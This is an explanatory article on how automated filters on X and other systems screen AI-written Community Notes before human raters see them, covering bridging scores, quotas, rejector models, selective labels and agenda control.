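# How AI pre-screening changes what human raters approve in bridging systems

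## Bridging scores and the AI filters placed before them

Bridging systems choose which texts a divided public sees by favouring those approved by people who usually disagree, rather than those with the most approvals. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an open-source algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes every user will see. The feature began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and other platforms have since copied it. Under the rule in Meta's *Community Notes*, for instance, a note appears on a post only if people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Researchers also apply bridging to group consensus statements, which are short texts meant to express what a divided group can jointly accept.

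People wrote every note until 2025, when X opened the system to AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026. Only people rate the notes, but software now discards many drafts before anyone can rate them.

Suppose a post claims that a city's new bus lanes have doubled ambulance response times, and an AI system drafts five notes about it. The first says the claim is false because ambulances use the lanes too. The second says the delays are real but a closed bridge caused them. The third says the chart in the post comes from a different city. The fourth gives only the official figures, and the fifth says the post needs no note because it is an opinion about transport policy. A filter passes the first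 and fourth notes. Volunteers rate both, and the fourth appears under the post.

If the volunteers had seen all five drafts, a different note might have appeared, or none. Their approval of the official figures shows that they liked what the filter let through, but it doesn't prove that the filter works, because they never judged the three drafts they didn't see.

### How Community Notes scores a note

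Each volunteer marks a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed at Twitter, treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is how readily raters call notes helpful in general, and the rater intercept is one person's leniency compared with everyone else's. The rater factor and note factor are the estimated positions of the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. When the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive, and the model predicts a good rating from shared viewpoint alone. The note intercept, which is the note's bridging score, is the remaining approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

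The algorithm infers the rater factor from past ratings, without being given the rater's politics. On X, this factor corresponds fairly well to ideology. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones.

The algorithm fits the model by finding the values that bring predicted ratings closest to real ones, adding a penalty for every value that moves away from zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). So where viewpoint can account for a note's popularity, the model attributes the popularity to viewpoint and the intercept stays low. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they were more worried about publishing poor notes than about missing good ones.

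A note's score determines which of three statuses it gets. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a new note starts as Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it. At an intercept of about 0.40, it becomes Currently Rated Helpful (Helpful status, for short), and everyone on X sees it under the post. A note with a clearly negative intercept becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful. The cutoff for that was −0.08 in the 2022 paper and is −0.05 in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for publication, so a strongly partisan note stays hidden even with a good intercept. The production code has since gained other adjustments, but these rules are still its core.

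### Four raters and two notes

A toy example shows the effect. Ana, Ben and Cal have a rater factor of −1, and Dee has +1. The global mean is 0.5, and all four are equally lenient. They rate two of the bus-lane notes: the flat denial, which pleases supporters of the lanes, and the note about the closed bridge. The real algorithm estimates everything at once, but this example fixes the raters' values and solves only for each note's intercept and factor, applying the 2022 penalties once per note.

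| | Rater factor | Flat denial | Closed bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dee | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of Helpful ratings | | 75% | 75% |
| Note factor | | −0.50 | 0.16 |
| **Note intercept** | | **0.00** | **0.32** |

Three of the four raters approved each note, so an ordinary average with the same penalty would give both notes 0.24. The bridging formula separates them because a note factor of −0.5 reproduces every rating of the flat denial almost exactly, giving 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for Ana, Ben and Cal, and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for Dee. Viewpoint explains those ratings, which leaves nothing for the intercept to explain. No factor can do that for the note about the bridge, because Ana and Cal hold the same position but disagree about the note, while Dee, from the other side, agrees with Ana.

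With raters at −1 and +1, the intercept is roughly the average of the two sides' averages, minus the global mean, so Dee alone counts for as much as the other three raters together.

If Cal changes his mind about the closed-bridge note, its intercept rises to 0.48 and it passes the threshold, ignoring the real system's minimum number of ratings. If Dee is absent, the flat denial has unanimous praise from three raters on one side, but its intercept is still only 0.08. Without an opposing rater, the praise could reflect either quality or shared viewpoint, and the five-to-one penalty attributes most of it to viewpoint.

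Wojcik and colleagues had evidence that the bridging approach beats a simpler rule. Birdwatch at first recommended notes that at least 84% of raters called helpful. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes picked by that rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while people who saw notes picked by the bridging approach were 41% less likely. The researchers also used that wave to choose the algorithm, so the 41% is probably too high. In a new wave in April 2022, the reduction was 26%.

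If the AI filter removes the closed-bridge note before Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee can rate it, the flat denial fails and the post carries no note. The ratings data look normal and don't show that a better candidate existed.

### Why anyone would filter first

There is a good case for filtering notes before people rate them, because volunteers' time is limited. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status, and 54% of the notes stuck at Needs More Ratings had fewer. Li and Bakker point out that the penalty on intercepts also pulls lightly rated notes towards zero. If AI writers flood the queue, each note gets less attention and good notes stall along with bad ones. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for letting AI write notes while only people rate them, but they listed rater overload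 among the main risks of their proposal.

Many of the AI notes would also be unwelcome. The think tank R Street found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one, and it recommended pre-screening as a remedy. Li and Bakker saw the same complaint with their own AI writer. On posts that had both AI and human notes, critical raters ticked "not needed" for 36.6% of the AI notes and 25.7% of the human ones. The AI notes often drew this complaint because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

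A draft note can mislead people even if it is never approved. The Columbia Journalism Review described an unapproved draft that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of crowds in Boston to 2017. Screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post.

### Kinds of screener

A screener is any automated model or rule that determines whether a draft reaches human raters. The designs differ mainly in what they predict.

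The most elaborate filter simulates a panel of individual raters. A model learns from past ratings how different people rate, predicts the rating each would give a new draft, and combines the predictions into an expected note intercept. Li, De and colleagues proposed using this number to train AI writers, but it could also be used to sort finished drafts. Supernotes, a research system that merges several proposed notes into one, uses a similar simulated jury to pick its final text.

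Prompted partisan personas, in which a general-purpose language model answers as if it were a member of some group, require fewer resources. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes the usual prompts: a list of questions and answers about the person's background, a short first-person biography, or a line such as "You are a Republican". Work on group statements uses personas heavily. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses prompts that describe a person's characteristics both to write bridging statements and to build profiles of who prefers which statements.

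Bridging needs raters who really differ, and AI personas can fail to provide them. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) found that simulated fact-checkers performed nearly the same whatever their ideological profile, and treated this as a lack of bias. In a bridging screener it looks more like a defect, though the evidence is indirect because the study measured fact-checking performance rather than approval of notes. Language models also tend to choose numbers near the middle of a scale when asked for a rating. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tries to avoid this in its simulated legislature. Each simulated lawmaker compares a draft statement with its own earlier position, lists what the draft has left out or distorted, and gives a one-sentence verdict, which the system converts into a rating from 1 to 5. The system also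 uses the lists to revise the statement, so the simulated raters shape the text as well as score it.

A single classifier uses no raters. It learns from past notes and their outcomes and returns one number for a new draft, such as the chance of Helpful status. X's ClaimOpinion model, which Li and Bakker also used to check their drafts, is roughly of this type. A classifier has the advantage of learning directly from real verdicts, but it doesn't forecast approval from left and right separately, so its score doesn't show whether a rejected draft would have lacked support from one side or both.

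Fixed rules, such as requiring a working link, a maximum length or English text, don't predict anyone's opinion. In practice, they are used alongside models. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks on Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and volunteers help to revise. The checks reject non-English text and spam, as well as drafts that are stylistically unusual or that a language model scores low on accuracy.

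Strictly speaking, simulated raters are a model's predictions of how individual people or groups would rate an item. The predicted panel and the personas fit this definition, but the classifier and the rules do not. The panel is more trustworthy than a bare persona because it learns from real ratings, while the persona relies on what the language model has learned about Republicans or Democrats in general.

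For the bus-lane post, though, no human rated any draft that these filters rejected, whether the filter was a carefully fitted panel or a broken-link check. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because verdicts exist only for the cases that an earlier filter let through. A more accurate screener rejects fewer good drafts, but no one can tell that from the human ratings alone.

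### Where selection happens

Drafts can drop out at several points, and the loss is different at each.

Filtering starts with the choice of post. If a model judges that a post is unlikely to earn a published note, the system drafts no note or drops the draft. Li and Bakker's AI writer dropped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. A wrong call at this stage rules out any AI note on the post, although human volunteers can still write one.

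The next filter is the choice among drafts. A system may write several versions and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The post still gets a candidate, so nothing seems to be missing from the outside, but raters never see the alternative account, such as the one that mentions the closed bridge instead of flatly denying the claim.

The next step, rejecting drafts before submission, can overlap with the one before it. De and colleagues report that the Collaborative Notes system retries a failed draft up to ten times, so a check that looks pass-or-fail can end up choosing one wording out of several.

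The last kind of filter deletes notes after early ratings. X's own AI writer withdraws some notes after as few as three ratings. At least some people have seen the draft by then, and their ratings are real evidence. But a handful of early raters may all lean the same way, and in the toy case a single missing rater on one side was enough to sink a note's score.

The drafts that survive selection, together with anything human volunteers have written, make up the candidate pool: the set from which raters can choose.

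### Approval rate and miss rate

Two measures describe how a screener performs. The approval rate is the share of items let through by the screener that human raters then approve. On Community Notes, this is the share that reach Helpful status. Among items that people would have approved, the miss rate is the share that the screener blocked.

The standard in both cases is what people approve, which is not the same as what is true or useful. Truong and colleagues could measure the gap because they simulated notes and set each note's real helpfulness themselves. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of them under every condition tested. By this standard, blocking a good note that raters would have overlooked anyway does not count as a miss by the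 screener. Raters also learn from one note while judging another, so whether people "would have approved" a blocked draft may depend on which other notes were displayed.

Suppose a system drafts 100 notes, the screener passes 25, and raters approve 15. The approval rate is 60%, regardless of how many of the 75 blocked drafts raters would have approved. The miss rate, which is the share of approvable drafts that the screener blocked, is zero if they would have approved none of the 75, 25% (5 of 20) if they would have approved 5, and 80% (60 of 75) if they would have approved 60.

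Tightening the screener can improve the approval rate but worsen the miss rate. In the middle case, there are 20 good drafts. If the screener passes only the 10 drafts it scores highest and raters approve 9 of them, the approval rate rises to 90%, but the miss rate rises from 25% to 55%.

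## What is filtered on X before people rate

An AI-written note on X has to pass two layers of filters before a volunteer can rate it. X applies the first layer to every AI writer through the AI Note Writer API, the programming interface developers use to propose notes. The operator of each AI writer adds the second. Miller and colleagues, who built the interface and run its largest client, the Community Writer, described both layers in September 2026, with measurements from 2 to 29 June 2026.

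X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. A program can use the API to request posts that may need a note, have a draft scored, submit a note, delete it, and read its ratings. Human volunteers can write about any post at any time without the API.

### Fifty notes that no volunteer rates

A new AI writer starts in a test mode. It writes notes about real posts, but X doesn't publish the notes, and volunteers don't rate them. To leave test mode, the writer must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, a process X calls earn-in. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier that X trained on human notes and rating tags. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful.

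For the ClaimOpinion check, X scores notes that have already reached Helpful status and sets thresholds at the 20th and 5th percentiles of those scores. At least 30% of the applicant's notes must score above the 20th percentile, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th.

A writer with 50 notes passes with 15 (30%) above the higher mark, 20 between the two marks and 15 (30%) below the lower one, even though those last 15 score worse than nearly every published note. A writer with 34 notes above the higher mark and 16 below the lower one fails. The check is therefore better at keeping out writers who produce a lot of poor notes than at finding writers who are consistently good.

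Of the 65 accounts that began earn-in, 13 never submitted the required 50 notes. Of the 52 that did, 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check, or about one in ten. The other 47 passed, but 15 of them never published a note for volunteers to rate. Of the 32 that did, 19 are still active. Many more accounts dropped out by themselves than failed the check. Most of the filtering on X happens later, on individual drafts.

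### What ClaimOpinion can and can't predict

X made ClaimOpinion by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on past Community Notes to predict each note's status and the tags raters attached to it. Raters use the tags to give their reasons, for example that a note addresses the claim or contains opinion or speculation. X intends a high score to mean that a note answers the post's claim without adding opinion. Li and Bakker used the score to catch opinionated phrasing that their prompts had failed to prevent. ClaimOpinion doesn't look anything up, so a neutrally worded error can score well.

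X's *Evaluate Community Notes* page documents the scoring function. A developer submits a note's text and a post ID and gets back a single number, with no separate forecast of approval from each side. A draft that both sides find moderately useful can therefore score the same as one that only one side likes.

The training labels carry some information about viewpoint, because Helpful status depends on bridging, but ClaimOpinion reduces this to one prediction. A breakdown by side is available only after volunteers have rated the note. X's *Search Community Notes Written*, the page for tracking submitted notes, lists separate counts of Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful ratings from people with negative, neutral and positive rater factors.

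The same model, ClaimOpinion, screens the work of many AI writers. X uses it to admit them, Li and Bakker used it to check finished notes, and the Community Writer uses it to choose between drafts. If it undervalues some kind of note, all of these writers will tend to lose that kind of note.

### Feeds and quotas

An AI writer that has passed earn-in can write only about posts that X supplies in four feeds, according to how strongly users have signalled that a post is misleading. Users signal this explicitly by requesting a note, or indirectly, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. A post first enters the largest feed, called XXL, and moves into smaller ones as signals accumulate. The Small feed has about 430 posts a day and the XXL feed about 24,400.

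New writers see only the Small feed. To see more, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires that its Helpful notes outnumber its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over 90 days. The hit rate is:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

X calculates a writer's hit rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and normally uses whichever is higher. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. The hit rate sets how many notes the writer may submit each day. The last column of this table assumes that every note counts towards the rate and that none ends up Not Helpful.

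| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Raising a writer's hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies its daily quota by ten and its daily output of Helpful notes by twenty. The quota falls to two notes a day if eight of the writer's last ten verdicts were Not Helpful, and a writer with a larger quota can't submit more than five times its recent daily average.

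This arrangement rewards accurate prediction and penalizes submitting drafts that have only a fair chance of Helpful status. A new note raises the hit rate only if its chance of Helpful status, minus its chance of Not Helpful status, exceeds the current rate. Suppose a writer with a 20% hit rate has a draft with a 12% chance of Helpful status and no chance of Not Helpful. The draft is better than an average human note, since 10.4% of human notes with enough ratings to judge become Helpful and 9.0% become Not Helpful. The writer should still discard it because 12% is below the current rate of 20%. An AI writer that performed like the average human would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

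The rule is hardest on notes about divisive subjects. A note that only six people rate doesn't affect the 14-day hit rate, but a note that forty people rate along party lines counts as a failure. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 15.8% of AI notes about politics reached Helpful status from September 2025 to March 2026, compared with 22.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. If those figures were hit rates, a writer covering politics could submit about 250 notes a day and one covering celebrities and entertainment could submit 500.

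Operators are penalised for notes that don't reach Helpful status, even if the notes are accurate. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and the state's governor disputed it, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none reached Helpful status. An operator who specialises in such rumours will therefore have a smaller quota than one who corrects film trivia.

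The quota makes sense because each submission takes up unpaid raters' time, and X gives more of that time to writers whose notes have proved worth reading.

### From a post to one draft

X runs the Community Writer through the same public API as outside developers, with the same earn-in and quotas. The system first filters posts with its Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will eventually carry a Helpful note from any author. The inputs include the post's views, replies, age and language, a numerical summary of its text, and the post author's history with Community Notes. The model discards 83% of posts in the XXL feed. Posts in the Small feed bypass it.

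Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, then research each surviving post. Grok 4.20 works from a detailed prompt. CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Either model can decline to write a note if it finds the post accurate or can't find adequate sources.

Each model produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best one from each model. If two models each drafted three notes about the bus lanes, four of the six would be dropped at this point, without any further check on whether they were good enough to publish.

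The two finalists go to filters that Miller and colleagues call rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised version of Grok, which X trained to predict whether a note on a given post will reach Helpful status. The Community Writer queries it five times for each note and sets a more lenient threshold when user demand for a note is stronger.

The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 notes that most recently became Helpful and its 100 notes that most recently became Not Helpful or that the system deleted because of poor ratings. Its prompt permits a rejection only if the draft repeats a specific, identifiable mistake from the failed notes.

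The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with pictures or video. It receives images of the post and of the pages the note cites, and checks whether they match. For instance, if a note says a video is old, the cited page must contain the same video. A draft that fails the first time gets three more attempts and must pass all of them.

If both final notes pass the rejectors, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the Grok 4.20 note. This lets X compare two notes that passed, but it provides no human ratings of notes the rejectors blocked.

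The system may also try a post again after a 45-minute delay if it first handled the post within 45 minutes of publication. If a submitted note hasn't reached Helpful status, the system may draft a revision one hour and three hours after submission. A Revision Rejector then checks whether the new version differs enough to justify more of the raters' time.

The table follows posts through the four feeds during the 28 days. A post can appear in more than one feed.

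| Feed | Posts in the feed | Posts left after the post model | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

Across the four feeds, the Community Writer had at least one draft in 195,504 cases and submitted a note in 37,570 of them, or 19%. In the XXL feed the rate was 12%, because the system raises its ClaimOpinion and Helpfulness Rejector thresholds where users have given weaker signals.

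Depending on the feed, between 7.9% and 10.5% of posts with a submitted note ended up with one rated Helpful, and the Small and XXL feeds tied for the highest rate. X adjusted the thresholds to keep this approval rate high, so it stays similar whether the system discards 70% or 88% of its drafted cases.

### Deletion after three ratings

Once a note is shown to volunteers, a Deletion Model checks its ratings every 60 seconds. The model is a logistic regression, which converts counts into a probability. It uses the numbers of Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, and the raters' tags, separated by whether the raters have negative, neutral or positive rater factors. No other filter in the Community Writer receives the two sides' opinions separately. If a note has three or four ratings, the model deletes it only if the predicted probability that it will fail is very high. The threshold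 is lower for notes with five or more ratings.

Deleting a note saves volunteers the time of rating it, but X still counts the note in the total when it calculates the hit rate. Deletion also spares the writer the further penalty for a Not Helpful verdict, so the writer has a reason to delete a doubtful note early.

According to an early Birdwatch data guide, later releases of the public data omit the text of deleted notes but keep each note's ID, creation time, hashed author ID and status history. Researchers can therefore count the deletions, but they need an older copy of the data to read what X's system deleted.

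### Which filters X has tested

Miller and colleagues evaluated two of the filters, the post model and the Deletion Model, separately. The post model allows an unusually direct check because people also write notes about posts that the Community Writer ignores. The researchers excluded the Community Writer's own notes and checked whether the post model had kept the posts on which other writers wrote successful notes.

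Their coverage figures allow a rough estimate of the post model's miss rate. The XXL feed contained 73.4% of all posts on X that ended up with a human-written Helpful note before the model pruned it, and 55.8% afterward. The model therefore dropped about 24% of the posts in the feed that received such a note. The same calculation gives 8% for the XL feed and 2% for the Large feed.

The eventual loss is probably smaller than 24%, since a post the model drops from the XXL feed may pass after it moves into a smaller one. The estimate also concerns posts rather than drafts. A successful human note shows that the post was worth a note, but raters might not have approved the AI's draft.

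The researchers tested the Deletion Model on past notes that had continued to collect ratings. They gave the model each note's first few ratings and compared its prediction with the eventual verdict. The predictions improved as more ratings arrived, so deletions after three or four ratings rest on the weakest evidence, and X's stricter threshold at that stage is sensible.

No equivalent test exists for the rejectors or for the choice between drafts. Miller and colleagues report how the whole system performed, but not the rejectors' error rates or how the system performed without them. No volunteer rated the rejected notes, so the selective labels problem applies here.

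The Community Writer is open-source, and the release includes the full prompts for both writing models and all four rejectors, as well as the training code for the post model and the Deletion Model. The system also records each post's features every time the post appears in a feed. But Miller and colleagues describe no public release of the drafts that the rejectors blocked.

Other operators publish more of their refusals. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes an AI writer that Mahadevan runs on US politics in support of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. He expects it to have a low helpfulness rating because of its subject. His website shows how many posts drop out at each stage and why, and lists recent posts that the bot decided not to note. These refusals still have no human ratings.

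### The case for screening

Volunteers don't have time to rate all the notes that AI can write. Already, 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs for Helpful status.

The funnel figures indicate how much worse the shortage could get. If the Community Writer had submitted one note in each of the roughly 158,000 cases where it had a draft but submitted nothing, those notes would have needed about 1.6 million ratings to reach ten each. In R Street's data, volunteers supplied about 34 million ratings in a little under seven months, or about 4.6 million every four weeks. The extra notes would have used up about a third of four weeks' ratings. The estimate is rough, because the periods differ and some posts appear in the funnel more than once, but it explains why X can't let people rate everything.

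A screener that occasionally blocks a good draft could still increase the number of good notes that readers see, because most of the notes it blocks would have stayed undecided while taking ratings away from better ones.

The Community Writer's results fit that argument. It wrote 41% of the notes that volunteers could rate and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, and it used 22% of all ratings. For each Helpful note, it used about a quarter as many ratings as the other writers did. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top writers, a group that includes only 3.5% of active human writers.

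Miller and colleagues also suggest that volunteers may stay longer because they enjoy seeing a note they rated go public. They haven't measured this, but it is plausible.

R Street found a similar advantage for AI writers in general. AI notes received 304 ratings for every Helpful note, while human notes received 908. The same data also support stricter screening. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, in 16% of all ratings on AI notes, and R Street estimates that this took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

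Independent operators have also found from experience that they need better filtering. Young described his early AI writer in *World's First AI Community Note*, then planned much better filtering for bad notes. R Street reports that a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions improved the results.

These figures show that the Community Writer as a whole uses ratings efficiently, but not how much of that efficiency comes from the rejectors. The system also chooses its posts carefully, writes quickly, and deletes weak notes so that they stop collecting ratings. Each of these would lower the number of ratings per Helpful note even if the rejectors chose at random.

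Besides screening notes, X could address the shortage by directing volunteers towards notes by writers with a strong record, as R Street recommends. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and projected that 6,193 of them would become Helpful if volunteers rated them. That projection is probably too high, because R Street assumed that the neglected notes would succeed as often as those that had received a verdict. Volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so some of the neglected notes are likely to be worse. Still, directing volunteers has an advantage over blocking notes, because low-priority notes remain available to rate.

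### How much of Community Notes this affects

These filters shaped a small part of what readers saw in 2025 and about half of it by mid-2026. AI writing grew very fast between the published counts, which is largely why they look inconsistent.

The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day in the first months of the API. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that the most productive of them had written 1,143 notes by November, of which 174 were Helpful. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that by May 2026 eight AI accounts wrote just over half of all visible notes.

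| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of all notes | Share of Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Late 2025 | Eight AI accounts | | 5–10% |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | | 50.3% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2–29 June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 41% | 52% |

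R Street's 13.9% is an average over seven months. AI writers went from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February, and their share of all notes rose from 0.2% to 12.7% over the period, so the average is weak evidence of their activity at the end. The May and June counts come after much more growth and are consistent with each other.

The eight accounts may not have eight independent operators. Indicator described the people behind the AI notes as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reported in October that X runs the six dominant AI writers. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts. It would need several because in June it submitted notes on more than 1,300 posts a day from the four feeds, and each account may submit at most 500 a day. About half of the notes that readers see therefore pass through one set of rejectors.

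People still provide a partial check. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 30% have no AI note, so human writers succeed on many posts that the AI writers skip or screen out. Another 42% have only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that human writers saw the AI note and didn't feel the need to write another. That is probably true of some, but others may never have come across the post.

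Estimates of how often AI notes succeed also vary. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached Helpful status, while De and colleagues report 14.1% and 9.0%. The human figures are almost identical, so the gap between the AI figures probably comes more from differences in the period and the mix of AI writers than from the method of counting. The Community Writer's rate in June was lower still, at 7.9% to 10.5% of posts with a submitted note, depending on the feed. It covers the larger feeds, where fewer posts deserve a note, and its deleted notes count as failures.

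In Li and Bakker's full sample the order was reversed, and 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes reached Helpful status. Only 814 of the 1,597 posts in that sample had both kinds of note. On those posts, about two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes, and the human notes received more ratings.

R Street also calculated that, among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. This measure excludes notes that too few people rated, but it also excludes notes that stayed undecided because only one side liked them. A writer can therefore score very well while producing many notes that fail to bridge.

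All of these success rates cover only submitted notes. In the XXL feed, 946 posts received a Helpful note, which is 10.5% of the posts where the Community Writer submitted a note and 1.2% of those where it had a draft. A human volunteer's weak notes usually enter the public record, but most of the Community Writer's rejected drafts don't. R Street's finding that AI notes succeed twice as often as human ones therefore compares AI writers that privately discard many drafts with nearly everything that people chose to submit.

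## How a narrower candidate pool changes the winner

A screener makes the candidate pool smaller, raises the average quality of the drafts in it, and often makes those drafts more alike. The approval rate reflects the improvement in quality but not the loss of variety, which can outweigh that improvement.

Suppose an AI writer has four different drafts about the bus-lane post, each with an independent 10% chance of reaching Helpful status. All four fail 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the post gets a note 34% of the time. Now suppose a screener picks four other drafts with a 20% chance each, but all four give the official figures in nearly the same words. Raters who reject one will reject them all, so the post gets a note only about 20% of the time, even though each draft is twice as likely to be approved.

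| Four drafts | Chance of each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Different, unscreened | 10% | 34% |
| Near-duplicates, screened | 20% | 20% |
| Different, screened | 20% | 59% |

Real drafts fall somewhere between independence and duplication. Even very different notes on the same post can fail together, because raters may think the post needs no note. If that is true of half of all posts, and each draft has a 20% chance of succeeding on the other half, the average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds drops from 34% to 30%.

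The same arithmetic supports screening when ratings are scarce. At about ten ratings per note, four drafts take 40 ratings. If volunteers gave those 40 ratings to four posts, each with one draft that had a 20% chance of approval, they would produce 0.8 noted posts on average. Four varied drafts on a single post, each with a 10% chance, would produce 0.34. Varied drafts are therefore worth the extra ratings mainly on posts that matter a lot, such as those with a very large audience. Four near-duplicates are wasteful on any post, since the last three use 30 ratings and add almost nothing.

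### Agenda control

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, agenda control is the power to decide what people vote on. Whoever sets the options limits the possible results, even if everyone votes freely.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level fixed by law. The official knows what voters want and seeks the largest budget that a majority will accept.

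Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $6 million, this voter will accept anything up to $14 million, so the official proposes $14 million and wins. If the fallback is worse, at $2 million, the official can get $18 million. This works even though everyone votes honestly, because $10 million is never on the ballot.

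*The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, studies a change in Oregon's rules for school budgets. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a proposed budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, and officials had much less power to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with it.

If raters on Community Notes don't approve a note, the post appears without one. A volunteer who thinks the bus-lane post is badly misleading might rate a mediocre note Helpful because the only visible alternative is to leave the claim unanswered. That rating doesn't show that the volunteer would have chosen the mediocre note over the one about the closed bridge.

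A good fallback also protects voters less if the official can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point. The Community Writer also revises and resubmits notes, but it has no favourite policy to steer towards, so the parallel is loose.

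### Removing a candidate

A second line of research is about how an election's organiser, known as the chair, could remove candidates to make a favourite win or to stop someone from winning. *Anyone but Him* traces this research to work by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1992.

Suppose ten residents each vote for one of three statements about the bus lanes. Four vote for A, three for B and three for C, so A wins. C's supporters rank B second. If the chair deletes C before the vote, B beats A by six votes to four, though nobody has changed their mind. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) calls this kind of deletion candidate suppression.

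Community Notes is less exposed to this trick because volunteers rate each note separately. If a screener deletes the closed-bridge note, its supporters' ratings don't transfer to the flat denial. The deletion frees some of their time for other notes, but the main loss is the deleted note itself. A screener can block a note by deleting it, a case election researchers usually exclude as too easy. For example, the definitions in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) allow a chair who wants to stop a candidate to delete only that candidate's rivals.

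When a group ranks possible consensus statements and a voting rule picks one winner, removing a third statement can change the result, as in the example. Small groups get little protection from the difficulty of working out which candidates to delete, which researchers have studied as a possible safeguard for elections. *Elections with Few Voters* (2014) found that, under every voting rule it examined, working out how to block a candidate by adding or deleting others is computationally easy when there are few voters.

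### A screener without a goal

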